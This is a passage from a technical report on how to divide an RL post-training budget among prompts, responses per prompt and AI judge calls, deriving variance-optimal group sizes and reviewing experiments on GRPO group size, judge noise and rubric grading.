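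The invented pilot had $S_P$ = 85.5, $S_R$ = 36 and $S_J$ = 18. The calculations below apply these values to a budget of 960 judge calls.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Calls per response | Variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 3 | 2.27 | 1.51 |
| 120 | 8 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 240 | 4 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 960 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Every row has 960 judge calls, so judge noise contributes 0.019 to each. Nearly all the improvement comes from using more prompts. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that if only the number of responses is limited, one response per prompt is best until the prompts run out.

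### Adding costs

Prompts aren't always free, though. In rubric-based training, for instance, someone may have to write criteria for each one. Let a prompt cost $c_P$, a response $c_R$ and a judge call $c_J$, so that the total cost is $P(c_P + n c_R + nm c_J)$. Doubling P doubles the cost and halves the variance. The best n and m therefore minimise the product of the two, which doesn't depend on P:

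$$\left(S_P + \frac{S_R}{n} + \frac{S_J}{nm}\right)\left(c_P + c_R n + c_J nm\right)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at least $(\sqrt{c_P S_P} + \sqrt{c_R S_R} + \sqrt{c_J S_J})^2$. It reaches that minimum when the sample sizes per prompt (1 prompt, n responses and nm calls) are proportional to $\sqrt{S_P/c_P}$, $\sqrt{S_R/c_R}$ and $\sqrt{S_J/c_J}$. Dividing each sample size by the one before it gives

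$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_P S_R}{c_R S_P}}, \qquad m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_R S_J}{c_J S_R}}$$

This is Neyman allocation with costs, applied to levels of sampling instead of separate items. Medical statisticians use the rule for $n^*$ in trials where each therapist treats a group of patients. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* gives the best number of patients per therapist as the square root of a cost ratio times a variance ratio. *Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment* gives similar advice for measuring people's exposure to a hazard. When people differ a lot, it recommends measuring as many as possible once each, unless recruiting them is expensive.

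This report derives the formula for $m^*$ by adding judge calls as a third level after prompts and responses. The formula assumes that prompts are a random sample, that every prompt gets the same n and m, that judge noise is independent between calls, and that costs add up. It leaves out judge bias, which no choice of m can reduce.

Suppose $S_R$ = 0.5, $S_J$ = 0.8 and $c_R$ = 1. If a judge call costs 0.1, then $m^* = \sqrt{0.8/0.05} = 4$. If a judge call costs 4, then $m^* = \sqrt{0.8/2}$, or about 0.63, and the trainer should judge each response once. The table shows the product $(S_R + S_J/m)(c_R + m c_J)$, which is proportional to the variance from responses and judging at a fixed cost.

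| Calls per response | Judge call costs 0.1 | Judge call costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 11.9 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 19.8 |

With the cheap judge, the second call gives most of the benefit, and eight calls are no better than two. With the expensive judge, a second call makes the estimate worse because it uses money that could have bought new responses. Comparing m = 1 with m = 2 shows that a second call is worthwhile only if $(m^*)^2$ is more than 2.

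If $m^*$ is below 1, each response gets exactly one judge call. A response and its call together have variance $S_R + S_J$ and cost $c_R + c_J$, so these sums replace $S_R$ and $c_R$ in the formula for $n^*$.

Ye and Benton averaged six gradings per response from their small judge. If judge noise and response variance were equal, six would be the best number only if a response used 36 times as much of the budget as a judge call. That could be true of a long response and a small judge, but not of a short response and a large judge that reasons before it answers. A reward model usually gives the same response the same score every time, in which case its $S_J$ is zero and a second call adds no information.

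### A new response or a second call

Suppose now that only judge calls cost anything. This is roughly the situation when a small model is in training and the judge is a large commercial model. A trainer with a fixed number of prompts and M judge calls in total can write the variance as

$$\frac{S_P}{P} + \frac{S_R}{Pn} + \frac{S_J}{M}$$

Only the middle term depends on how the trainer uses the calls, and it shrinks as n grows, so the best plan is to judge each response only once. For a single prompt with one judged response, judging that response again lowers the variance from $S_R + S_J$ to $S_R + S_J/2$, while judging a new response lowers it to $(S_R + S_J)/2$. The variance with a new response is lower by $S_R/2$, however noisy the judge is.

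Zhu and colleagues had five models answer MT-Bench questions and judge the answers. With five judge calls per question, a trainer could have all five judges score one response, or have each judge score a different response. The study's variance estimates imply that the second plan has 32% to 41% less variance for responses from Qwen, Llama and GPT-5.2, not counting the variance between questions. For Gemini and Claude, the two plans have the same estimated variance, because the estimated variance between responses to the same question was zero.

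Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges in this way because it also cancels differences in how strictly they score. At five calls per MT-Bench question, rotation gave 27% to 40% less variance than picking a judge at random for each response.

In training, however, rotating judges within a group would be a mistake, because a response that happened to get a lenient judge would look better than the rest. For Qwen's responses on MT-Bench, the variance between judges was 0.95 and the variance between responses only 0.27, so differences between judges would outweigh differences in quality. A trainer with several judges can instead have one judge score each prompt's whole group and rotate judges between prompts.

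### Estimating the training gradient

The best split for an average score is useless for training with GRPO or RLOO, because a group of one response has nothing to be compared with. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that a group's contribution to the gradient, with a leave-one-out baseline, is an average over all pairs of its responses. The pair j and k contributes

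$$\frac12\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k|x)\right](r_j - r_k)$$

which makes the response with the higher reward more likely and the other less likely. Statisticians call an average over pairs like this a U-statistic, and its variance has a known form.

Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, use that form to write the expected squared error of the gradient as

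$$\frac{V_P}{P} + \frac{V_1}{Pn} + \frac{V_2}{Pn(n-1)}$$

Here $V_P$ is the variance of the true gradient from one prompt to another. $V_1$ is the within-prompt variance that would remain if the trainer knew the model's average reward on each prompt and used it as the baseline. The $V_2$ term is the added error from estimating that baseline with the other n − 1 responses. On five mathematical tasks, Gong and colleagues measured a ratio of $V_2$ to $V_1$ between 0.91 and 1.01. If both equal W, the last two terms add up to

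$$\frac{W}{P(n-1)}$$

so the within-prompt part of the variance is proportional to 1/(n − 1).

Now fix the number of responses in a training step at R, so that P = R/n. The variance is then

$$\frac{1}{R}\left[V_P\, n + \frac{W n}{n-1}\right] = \frac{1}{R}\left[V_P\, n + W + \frac{W}{n-1}\right]$$

A larger group means fewer prompts, which raises the first term, but it also gives a better baseline, which lowers the last. Setting the derivative to zero gives $V_P = W/(n-1)^2$, or

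$$n^* = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{W}{V_P}}$$

Gong and colleagues publish this result with $V_2$ in place of $W$. An earlier version by Zhou and colleagues omits the 1 because they approximated $n(n - 1)$ by $n^2$.

Suppose W is nine times $V_P$. The best group size is then 4, and the variance in units of $V_P/R$ is as follows.

| Responses per prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative variance | 20 | 16 | 18.3 | 25.6 |

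Any group size from 3 to 6 gives a variance within 5% of the minimum, and doubling the group from 4 to 8 raises the variance by only 14%. A group of 2 has the same variance as a group of 10, so if the trainer is unsure of $n^*$, it's safer to choose a group a few responses too large than a few too small. In general, the increase over the minimum is $(n-n^*)^2/(n-1)$ in the same units.

The measured ratios vary widely between tasks. Gong and colleagues estimated them at training step 150, using gradients for the last four of the model's 28 blocks of layers. The table shows the best group sizes implied by these estimates and how much more variance other sizes would produce.

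| Task | $V_2/V_P$ | Best n | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting number bases | 7 | 3.6 | +20% | +0.3% | +20% | +74% | +420% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6.3 | +47% | +5% | +1% | +16% | +134% |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7.4 | +50% | +7% | +0.1% | +8% | +87% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 291 | 18.1 | +73% | +19% | +4% | +0.1% | +10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k (harder mathematics) | 507 | 23.5 | +78% | +21% | +6% | +0.6% | +4% |

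A group of 8 would be within 20% of the best variance on all five tasks, and within 6% on four. A trainer without a good estimate of the ratio could reasonably start with 8. However, answers on these tasks are scored only as right or wrong, and the ratios may differ when an AI judge scores helpfulness or harmlessness. Lower gradient variance also doesn't guarantee a better model, so training experiments are needed to test whether the model improves.

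The best group size n doesn't depend on the budget R, so a trainer with a larger budget should keep n the same and use more prompts. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about their version of the rule.

The rule assumes a leave-one-out baseline, no division by the standard deviation, the same number of responses for every prompt, and a cost only for responses. If each prompt also costs $c_P$, and a response with its judge calls costs $C$, the ratio inside the square root is multiplied by $1 + c_P/C$. The rule also does not account for the optimisers used in real training, such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, or for the several updates often made from one batch.

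### Adding judge noise to the gradient

Gong and colleagues assume that a response always gets the same reward. Their algebra also works for a noisy judge, since it only requires each response and its score to be an independent draw for the prompt. If the noise has the same variance for every response, it adds equally to $V_1$ and $V_2$. The two additions combine to

$$\frac{V_J}{Pm(n-1)}$$

where $V_J$ is the contribution of judge noise to W when each response gets one call.

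Adding a new response therefore reduces even judge noise more than judging an existing response again. With eight judge calls for one prompt, the noise variance is $V_J/4$ for two responses judged four times each, $V_J/6$ for four responses judged twice each, and $V_J/7$ for eight responses judged once each. The variance from the responses themselves also falls as the group grows, so if only judge calls count against the budget, judging each response once is best for the gradient as well.

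If generating responses also costs something, let $V_R$ be the part of W that isn't judge noise, so that $W = V_R + V_J/m$. If prompts are free and the trainer uses the best group size, the best number of calls at a fixed total cost is

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_R V_J}{c_J\left(V_R + \sqrt{W V_P}\right)}}$$

Because W depends on m, the trainer has to try a few values of m to find the one that fits. The term $\sqrt{W V_P}$ lowers the number of calls and has no counterpart in the formula for an average score. It matters little when $V_P$ is small. At the ratio measured on GSM8K, it is only about 6% of W.

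The best group size also increases with judge noise. If $V_R$ is nine times $V_P$ and judge noise adds another seven times $V_P$, $W$ rises to sixteen times $V_P$ and the best group size goes from 4 to 5.

$V_P$ is hard to estimate because it is small compared with the other variances. The variance of the groups' gradients is a biased estimate because it also includes within-prompt variance. At the ratios measured on GSM8K, using it in a pilot with groups of 8 would overestimate $V_P$ about 46-fold and lead the trainer to choose groups that are much too small. Subtracting the excess, as in an ordinary analysis of variance, removes the bias but can leave an estimate near or below zero, which would imply an enormous group. Gong and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing the group size with the lowest upper confidence bound on the variance. This method had the lowest average error of the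 three in 27 of 30 pilot designs.

### When noise becomes bias

So far, judge noise has only added variance, which disappears with enough prompts, because the average score and the leave-one-out gradient are both correct on average for any n and m. Applying a threshold, choosing the best response and dividing by a standard deviation are nonlinear operations, so noise also shifts their average result.

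Suppose a trainer wants to know the share of prompts on which the model's average score is below 50. With the invented pilot's mean of 67 and its variances, and assuming normal distributions, the true share is 3.3%. With one response and one judge call per prompt, the measured share would be 7.5%, because noise pushes more prompts below the threshold than above it. Testing more prompts would not correct this error, and even a million would give an estimate of about 7.5%. Four responses per prompt would lower the figure to 4.4%, and sixteen would lower it to 3.6%.

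Choosing the best response has a similar problem, because noise probably raised the highest score. If eight responses are equally good and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, the top score will be about 6 points too high on average. With sixteen responses, the error rises to about 7.5 points, while averaging four judge scores for each of the eight responses lowers it to about 3.

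This can also reverse the result that new responses are better than second calls. Suppose the judge's noise variance is four times the variance in response quality, both are normal, and the trainer has 16 judge calls for one prompt. The true quality of the response with the highest average score would be, on average:

| Responses | Calls per response | Quality of the chosen response (standard deviations above average) |
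|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.73 |

Eight responses judged twice are slightly better than sixteen judged once, but sixteen are better if the noise variance is less than about 2.3 times the response variance. Second calls are therefore only worth considering when the judge is very noisy or the responses are very similar.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, causes two kinds of distortion, one of which occurs even with a perfect judge. *GradAlign* (2026) gives a counterexample with three possible responses and groups of two, in which the division changes the update's expected direction. For instance, suppose the three responses are equally likely and have rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0. Without the division, training makes the response with reward 0.1 less likely because its reward is below the average of 0.37. With the division, only the sign of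 the reward difference in each group affects the update. The middle response has a higher reward than one alternative and a lower reward than the other, so on average the updates do not directly change its probability.

The other distortion comes from judge noise, which makes the group's standard deviation too large. In a large group, this shrinks the real differences between responses by a factor of about

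$$\sqrt{\frac{S_R}{S_R + S_J/m}}$$

With the pilot's values, the factor is 0.82 for one call per response and 0.94 for four. For a prompt whose responses are more alike (a variance of 4 instead of 36), it is 0.43 and 0.69. Noise therefore changes how much the real differences between a prompt's responses count in the update. Repeated calls can correct this, while extra prompts or responses can't.

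Removing the division is usually a simpler solution. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tried this with a reward model trained on human preferences, and GRPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses, rose from 57.0% to 61.2%. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used graded rewards for open-ended tasks and also found faster improvement and a higher peak reward without the division. It multiplied the advantages by a constant instead, so update size may explain part of the difference.

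### Nested simulation

Simulation researchers have studied the same kind of bias in nested simulation. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure with a financial example. A portfolio manager first simulates many possible states of the market a month from now, called outer scenarios. For each one, the manager runs several inner simulations of what happens afterwards and averages them to estimate the portfolio's expected loss. The manager then applies a function to these estimates, such as counting the scenarios with a loss above some limit. In alignment, prompts correspond to the outer scenarios and judged responses to the inner samples.

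For the share of scenarios beyond a threshold, the bias is proportional to 1/n and the variance to 1/P, as Feng and Song (2020), in *Optimal Nested Simulation Experiment Design via Likelihood Ratio Method*, explain in a review of earlier results. Let the bias be b/n, the variance a/P and the budget T = Pn. The expected squared error is then

$$\frac{b^2}{n^2} + \frac{a n}{T}$$

which is lowest at

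$$n = \left(\frac{2b^2T}{a}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of inner samples should therefore grow as $T^{1/3}$ and the number of outer scenarios as $T^{2/3}$. The typical error shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for an ordinary average.

If the budget grows eightfold, for example, the trainer should use twice as many responses per prompt and four times as many prompts. This halves the error, whereas the error of an average score would fall by almost two thirds. These rates apply when a trainer measures how many prompts the model fails too often, perhaps to decide which ones need more training. They should also apply to GRPO's division if the goal is to divide by each prompt's true standard deviation, because the bias from a finite group is also roughly proportional to 1/n. They don't apply to the average score or the leave-one-out gradient, for which the best group size stays constant.

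A trainer can sometimes remove the bias while keeping the number of inner samples constant, for example when estimating the variance between prompts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, study the variance of a conditional mean, which here is the variance of the prompts' average scores. If a trainer skips the pilot's step of subtracting the within-prompt part, their formula, with the pilot's variances and a normal distribution, gives a split of about 136 prompts with 7 responses each for a budget of 1,000 scores, and about 540 prompts with 15 responses each for 8,000 scores.

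Zhang and Chen obtain the faster $T^{-1/2}$ rate with a related correction that estimates the overall mean from a separate sample. Feng and Song cite an earlier result that, with such a correction, the best number of inner samples stays constant as the budget grows. A pilot that measures between-prompt variance can therefore use small groups and spend any extra budget on more prompts.

The number of inner samples can also stay constant if similar scenarios have similar averages. In *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2023) fit a smooth function to the results of all scenarios, so each result also helps estimate the averages of neighbouring scenarios. Under certain conditions, this restores the $T^{-1/2}$ rate with a fixed number of inner samples per scenario. A trainer could try the same with prompts by predicting the model's average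 score on each prompt from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning.

It's doubtful whether model behavior varies smoothly enough across prompts for this, especially in safety training. A small change in wording can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and a smooth function would average the two cases. The theory also requires scenarios to cover a bounded region without gaps, which is hard to guarantee for text.

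Varying the number of responses per prompt can also reduce the error at a threshold. A prompt with an average score of 90 is clearly above a threshold of 50 after a few responses, while one with an average of 52 needs many more. Zhang, Feng and colleagues cite a sequential method that gives extra inner samples to the scenarios closest to the threshold, relative to the uncertainty in their estimates. Its expected squared error shrinks at a rate close to $T^{-4/5}$, compared with $T^{-2/3}$ for an equal split.

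## What training experiments show about responses per prompt

The formula $n^* = 1 + \sqrt{W/V_P}$ gives the group size that minimizes the variance of a single update. The quality of the final model also depends on how many updates the budget allows and how often training returns to the same prompts. In most experiments that vary the group size, small groups do better on a small budget and large groups on a large one. But nearly all of these experiments use mathematics or other tasks where a program can check the answer, so they leave out the cost and noise of an AI judge.

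### How the best group size grows with the budget

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, ran the largest study of this question, using about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs. They measure the budget as the total number of responses,

$$C = P \times n \times U$$

where U is the number of updates. They mostly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, and checked the main result on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, the model solved each problem in the easy set 30% to 60% of the time, and each problem in the hard set at most once in sixteen attempts. The experiments covered groups of 8 to 2,048 responses and 32 to 1,024 prompts per update, with a limit on the product of the two.

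With 32 prompts per update, small groups of responses per prompt improved the model quickly, but the improvement levelled off early, and larger groups did better as the budget grew. On the easy set, the best group size rose to 512 and stayed there. On the hard set, the best size stopped rising sooner, and groups of 512 ended with a worse model than smaller groups did. Large groups also worked best at high budgets on the other two models, although the best size varied.

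Cheng and colleagues expected the levelling-off, because extra responses can't make up for a limited set of problems. When they cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size stopped rising at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting.

Smaller groups work better on hard problems, even though correct responses to these problems are rare. Cheng and colleagues explain that many of the extra responses in larger groups go to problems the model can't solve at all, while smaller groups leave more of the budget for updates on problems it can solve.

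Larger groups also help in different ways on the easy and hard sets. Cheng and colleagues measured how often at least one of four responses was correct, and how often all four were. On the easy set, getting all four right took larger groups than getting at least one right. On the hard set, larger groups mainly helped the model get at least one right. On problems the model had failed in all 128 attempts, larger groups kept improving the chance of at least one correct response, but groups of 64 were best for getting all four right.

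The all-four measure is usually the relevant one for safety training, because a model that refuses a dangerous request only three times out of four is not safe. If the model already behaves well fairly often, the easy-set result suggests using larger groups once the budget is big enough.

### When more prompts are better

Hardware often fixes the number of responses per update, so the trainer must choose between more prompts and more responses per prompt. On the easy set, more prompts worked better in runs with few updates, and more responses per prompt worked better in runs with many.

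Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on repeated prompts. With 8,192 responses per update, a run with 1,024 prompts and groups of 8 responses goes through all 6,000 problems in about six updates, while a run with 32 prompts and groups of 256 takes about 188. After 1,000 updates, the first run has used each problem about 170 times and the second only about five times. This reason for preferring large groups disappears if a trainer has enough prompts to use each one only once, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that more prompts per update may then be better.

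On the hard set, larger groups were better except at an intermediate number of updates. At that point, the model had begun to learn a few problems, and adding prompts kept it from overfitting to them.

The number of prompts mattered less than the group size, especially on the easy set. On that set, the validation score varied by 9.2% across group sizes and by 1.9% across numbers of prompts. On the hard set, it varied by 3.1% and 2.2%, respectively. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the group size n based on the total budget, keeping the number of prompts as small as stable training allows, and using the rest of the budget for more updates.

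They also found that training on some problems made the model worse at others, which they call interference. With groups of 8 responses per problem, the success rate on some problems from the easy set fell to near zero, even though the model had solved them at least 30% of the time before training. Groups of 128 improved performance more evenly for the same budget. In alignment training, a similar effect could worsen behaviour on one class of prompts even as the average score rises, so a trainer using small groups should check each class separately.

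### Five responses or 64

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found less benefit from large groups. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 10,000 school mathematics problems with either 5 or 64 responses per prompt. They ran the experiment once with problems the model had solved in at least 16 of 64 attempts and once with problems it had solved in at most 8.

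Groups of 5 and groups of 64 eventually reached similar accuracy. Groups of 64 needed fewer updates, but each update used nearly 13 times as many responses. For the same amount of computation, groups of 5 were ahead early in training, and groups of 64 later caught up or moved slightly ahead. The advantage of small groups was largest on the hard problems, when the measure was whether at least one of eight responses was correct.

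The size of the budget explains much of the disagreement with Cheng and colleagues, since both teams found that models learn more from a limited number of responses when groups are small. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) describes the same crossover in 7-billion-parameter models with groups of 4 to 32 responses per prompt.

Problem difficulty explains less of the difference between the two results. Both teams tested problems that the model rarely solved, but Cheng and colleagues found large groups most useful for producing at least one correct response, while Bansal and colleagues found small groups most efficient. Prompt reuse doesn't explain the difference either. For the same number of responses, the runs with groups of 5 went through the prompts 13 times as often as the runs with larger groups, but ended with the same performance.

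The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, is a more likely reason. Bansal and colleagues used the same rate for both group sizes. Cheng and colleagues raised it with the square root of the number of responses per update, because training with large batches was too slow at a constant rate. By their rule, the rate for groups of 64 should have been about 3.6 times the rate for groups of 5, so the comparison probably understates how efficient the larger groups can be.

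Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, give a theoretical reason to adjust the two together. For small learning rates $\eta$, they derive the improvement per response as

$$a\,\frac{\eta}{n} - b\left(\frac{\eta}{n}\right)^2$$

where a and b depend on the problem but not on $\eta$ or n. The improvement is greatest at $\eta/n = a/(2b)$, so an experiment that changes only n also moves training towards or away from the best learning rate. The formula implies that the rate should rise in proportion to n, but Cheng and colleagues found proportional scaling unstable at large batch sizes.

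None of this fully explains why large groups gave a better final model in one study but only an equally good one in the other. The smaller model may have had less room to improve.

### Groups of two

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of 2 responses per prompt with groups of 16 on mathematics problems. Training used 150,000 responses with the small groups and 1.2 million with the large ones. The paper reports that the small groups reached 98.1% of the large groups' average performance in 21% of the training time.

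That percentage includes what the models could already do before training. Average accuracy across the five combinations of model and training set and the five tests was 22.4% before training, 38.3% after training with groups of 2, and 39.4% after training with groups of 16. Groups of 2 therefore achieved about 94% of the improvement that groups of 16 did, with an eighth of the responses.

Wu and colleagues argue that the main purpose of a group of responses is to contrast better ones with worse ones, and that two are enough for this. They also argue that small groups can still turn up rare correct responses. Sampling two responses on each of eight visits to a prompt is at least as likely to produce a correct one as sampling sixteen in a single visit, provided the model doesn't get worse between visits.

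Group size also affects how much each prompt counts. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO's expected advantages about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times as large as in a group of two, where p is the pass rate. This factor is 2 when the model passes half the time and about 10 when it passes 1% or 99% of the time. Larger groups therefore give more weight to prompts with rare successes or rare failures under GRPO, but not under RLOO.

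Ties are the main disadvantage of very small groups. With pass-or-fail rewards, at least half of all two-response groups give no training signal. In a longer run, Wu and colleagues replaced these groups with new ones, and groups of 2 then did better than groups of 16 in less time. Replacing groups is less attractive when the judge is expensive, because the trainer still pays to judge the discarded ones.

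Smaller experiments give a similar picture:

- *Search-E1* (2026) reports a loss of 0.9 points when the group size fell from five to three, because more groups were all correct or all wrong.
- *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes much less stable training with groups of 2 than with groups of 4 or 8.
- In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), a model that locates items on a screen had average scores of 63.4% with groups of 4, 63.3% with groups of 8 and 63.5% with groups of 32.
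- *Prism-GRPO* (2026) tests a way of extracting a training signal from robot attempts that all succeeded or all failed. With 512 attempts per update, the method helped most with groups of 8 and made almost no difference with groups of 32, where such ties are rarer.

### Groups of 512

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 updates with 16 responses per prompt. They continued training it with either 16 or 512 responses per prompt.

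| Responses per prompt | Prompts per update | Total responses | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | | | | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 512 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 128 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 128 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With about the same total number of responses, models trained with larger groups scored 0.6 points higher on mathematics and code and 1.3 points higher on puzzles. Training with larger groups was also much faster, mainly because the hardware generates many responses to one prompt more efficiently, but this speedup doesn't help when judge calls are the limit.

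The runs with groups of 512 also used eight times as many responses per update and a learning rate about 2.8 times higher, so group size was not the only change. Liu and colleagues tested no sizes between 16 and 512, so groups of 64 might have worked just as well.

The reported share of responses in groups with a training signal was 62% with 512 responses per prompt and 41% with 16. This measure can make large groups look better at finding rare behaviour than they are. If a model misbehaves on 1% of its responses to a prompt, about 8% of groups of 8 give a training signal, compared with 47% of groups of 64. But 64 judge calls find an average of 0.64 bad responses whether they are spent on one group of 64 or eight groups of 8. The larger group only provides more good responses to compare with each bad one.

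### A fixed number of preference labels

*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) describes the same choice for preference training with a fixed number of human annotations. More prompts may help the model generalise, while ranking more responses to each prompt may teach it finer distinctions.

The choice of how many responses to score per prompt depends on how the trainer turns labels into pairs. Suppose the budget is 960 scored responses. Scoring two responses to each of 480 prompts gives 480 pairs. Scoring eight responses to each of 120 prompts gives 28 possible pairs per prompt, or 3,360 in total, but these pairs reuse the same 960 scores, so they contain much less information than 3,360 separate comparisons.

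*Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) describes West-of-N, which scores all N responses to each prompt to select a pair. With N set to 8, the same budget gives only 120 training pairs, so the selected pairs have to be much more useful than random ones to make up for their smaller number.

The experiment with groups of 2 is also relevant to online DPO, since a GRPO group with one correct and one incorrect response provides the same kind of contrast as a preference pair. It suggests that one pair per prompt can provide most of the benefit of a larger group. But Wu and colleagues graded responses by checking their answers, and their larger groups used more labels in total, so they didn't test how best to use a fixed number of preference labels.

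### Where the variance formula fails

The variance formula fits some of these results well. With the ratio that Gong and colleagues measured on GSM8K, the best group size is 18. For the same total number of responses, variance is 13% higher with groups of 5 and 10% higher with groups of 64. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' finding of similar final accuracy, but they kept the number of prompts per update fixed, so the agreement may be partly luck.

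The formula is less successful with groups of 2. On the harder mathematics problems in DAPO-Math-17k, it predicts about 77% more gradient variance with groups of 2 than with groups of 16 for the same number of responses. Wu and colleagues trained on a subset of these problems with groups of 2, using an eighth as many responses as with groups of 16, yet average accuracy was only about two points lower for the smaller model and one point lower for the larger. Final accuracy can evidently be much less sensitive to group size than gradient variance is.

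The formula also doesn't account for the number of updates. Cheng and colleagues consider a simplified model with only one prompt, where the remaining error after U updates is roughly

$$\frac{A}{nU} + \frac{B}{U}$$

with constants A and B. If the trainer can afford K responses, then $U = K/n$ and the error becomes $(A + Bn)/K$, so the smallest group is best. This is the opposite of what they found in training on many prompts with a large budget. They believe interference between prompts is the reason.

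The best group size on the easy set rose with the number of updates, even when the number of responses per update was fixed. The variance formula predicts this only if $W/V_P$ rises during training. Gong and colleagues measured the ratio at only one step, so a rise is possible, but overfitting to repeated prompts could produce the same pattern.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether large groups help by giving a more accurate baseline. They generated 256 responses per prompt and used the average reward of all 256 as the baseline, but updated the model on only 64. This worked about as well as ordinary groups of 64, while updating on all 256 worked better. They conclude that large groups help through broader exploration.

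The variance formula predicts the first part of this result. At a group size of 64, estimating the baseline adds only about 1/63, or 1.6%, to the within-prompt variance, so a better baseline could help almost not at all. With groups of 4, it would add about a third. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because an update on 256 responses averages out more noise than an update on 64.

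### Replacing the answer checker with a judge

Automatic checking costs almost nothing, so these experiments count responses rather than judge calls. With an AI judge, scoring 512 responses for each of 32 prompts would take 16,384 calls per update. At one cent per call, each update would cost about $164, compared with $2.56 for 8 responses per prompt.

A limited judge budget is usually small by the standards of these experiments. Cheng and colleagues found their largest groups best only at high budgets, which they measure in millions of responses. Guo and colleagues' 2,000-step run used about 512,000 responses. With 32 prompts per update, that many responses would allow 2,000 updates with groups of 8, but only 31 with groups of 512.

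Judge errors also weaken the case for large groups on hard prompts. If a model answers correctly 1% of the time, and the judge passes every correct response but also 2% of the incorrect ones, about two-thirds of the responses that pass are incorrect. Sampling more responses doesn't change that share. When only one response in a group of 16 passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of nearly 4, so a single wrongly passed response can have a large effect on the update.

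Larger groups can break ties that arise by chance, but they don't help when a judge gives nearly every response the same score, a problem that *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) describes.

Studies that train with AI judges generally use few responses per prompt. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) uses four, and a 14-billion-parameter judge scores each one from 1 to 10. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) uses eight and reserves one of the three GPUs in each run for the judge. These numbers were design choices, so they are weak evidence about the best number of responses per prompt.

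*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares ways of setting up a judge and finds that a more accurate setup isn't always more useful for training. Trainers should therefore compare group sizes using the judge they plan to train with, and test the final models against a standard other than that judge.

Rubrics increase the number of judge calls when the judge checks each criterion separately, as in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026). A step with 32 prompts, eight responses per prompt and ten criteria would take 2,560 calls.

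In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) reduce the amount of judging without making the groups smaller. They treat criteria like exam questions, which vary in difficulty and in how well they separate strong answers from weak ones. A small network predicts both properties from the prompt and the criterion. The trainer judges the whole group on the most informative criterion, updates its estimates of the responses' quality, and uses those estimates to choose the next criterion.

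In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 32 prompts per step, with eight responses per prompt and GPT-5.5 as the judge. Using half the grading criteria, the method being tested scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them. Using every criterion, it beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points, so halving the criteria lost nearly all of that gain, though each condition had only one training run. Halving the responses per prompt from eight to four would save the same number of judge calls but would more than double the within-prompt variance of the update, so cutting criteria may be the better way to save calls.

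## Deciding which responses to judge again

Repeated judge calls help much more with some responses than with others, so if a trainer makes second calls, it makes sense to distribute them unevenly. Which responses should get them depends on how the trainer will use the scores.

### How the aim changes the rule

Neyman allocation gives each response calls in proportion to its standard deviation, which minimises the total variance. But sometimes every score has to be reliable, for example when a human reviews any response that scores below some limit. The trainer then wants to keep the largest error small. If a response has standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and gets $m_i$ calls, its average score has variance $\sigma_i^2/m_i$. The largest of these variances is smallest when they are all equal, so the trainer should give calls in proportion to the variance $\sigma_i^2$ instead of the standard deviation.

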